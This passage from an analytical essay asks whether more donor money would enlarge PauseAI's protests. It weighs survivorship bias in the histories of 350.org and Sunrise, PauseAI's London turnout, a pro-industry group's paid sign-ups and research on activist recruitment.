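In its appeal to donors, PauseAI assumes that more money would bring many more people. The history of 350.org and Sunrise seems to offer only limited support for this. Both paid staff before their best-known protests, but researchers remember them because they succeeded, and groups that spent similar sums and disappeared left fewer records.

This survivorship bias can greatly lower the apparent cost of a movement. Sunrise raised about $1.3 million in 2025 dollars around the time of its breakthrough. If one in three such groups succeeds and the others cost the same, donors spend $3.9 million per success. Momentum's own record is one in three, but that probably leaves out some failures. If one in ten succeeds, the cost rises to $13 million.

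Even when a group grows after receiving money, the money may not have caused the growth. A funder that picks groups with capable leaders and good timing, as the Wallace Global Fund tried to do, may be picking groups that would have grown anyway, though perhaps more slowly.

Income at both Sunrise and 350.org also rose after their largest protests. Annual totals would show budgets and crowds growing together in these cases, so someone who looked only at those totals could easily mistake the higher income for a cause of the successful protests rather than a result.

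PauseAI's turnout in London grew without a large increase in its budget. Two people came to the first protest in 2023, about 20 in May 2024 and a few dozen in the summer of 2025. The joint march in February 2026 drew 300. By then PauseAI had a new executive team, but da Rui and Fournes say that activists had mostly planned that winter's public events before the leadership changed.

PauseAI was already paying the British chapter's costs before the London protest. The chapter had also gained a partner, Pull The Plug, which may have supplied half the crowd. The protest therefore suggests that a small amount of funding can help, but it is weak evidence of what ten times as much would do.

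News has had a clearer effect than money on how many people volunteer. PauseAI's sign-ups surged in September 2026 with no known increase in funding. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* lists five things movements need: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. If that is right, an extra million dollars would achieve little in a year when nothing alarmed the public, and much more in a month like September.

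Large budgets have also failed to draw crowds. Build American AI, a pro-AI-industry group, says that more than 500,000 grassroots supporters have signed up. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to recruit them. That is about as much as PauseAI spent in three years, or little more than a dollar per sign-up.

Brad Carson, who helps lead a rival political group, dismissed the list as "vaporware", but a list can still have political value. The cryptocurrency industry built a similar one and used it to show politicians that ordinary voters cared about its cause, and some of those voters occasionally called Congress. Still, clicking on an advertisement takes much less commitment than spending an afternoon at a march.

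A 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam, which da Rui and Fournes cite, helps explain this difference. He compared people who took part in Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 voter registration campaign in Mississippi, with people who applied and then withdrew. Nearly everyone in both groups believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organizing experience.

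Paying organizers can help create such relationships, while advertisements mostly reach people who already agree. How a group spends its money may therefore matter more than how much it spends, as McCarthy and Zald suggested. Sunrise's experience fits this, since it had spent its money on people who could help newcomers form hubs after the Pelosi sit-in.

In 2024, Holly Elmore suggested another reason for small crowds, saying that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, hiring more organizers to call the same supporters would have little effect. The organizers would have to recruit students, union members and others who are more used to protesting, as Irreplaceable is doing.

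The October walkouts could provide a better test than the histories of famous groups. Irreplaceable planned to give only some campuses a paid organizer. If it published attendance at every campus, researchers could compare those with and without organizers, although Irreplaceable probably sent its organizers to the most promising campuses. Choosing campuses at random next time would remove that bias.
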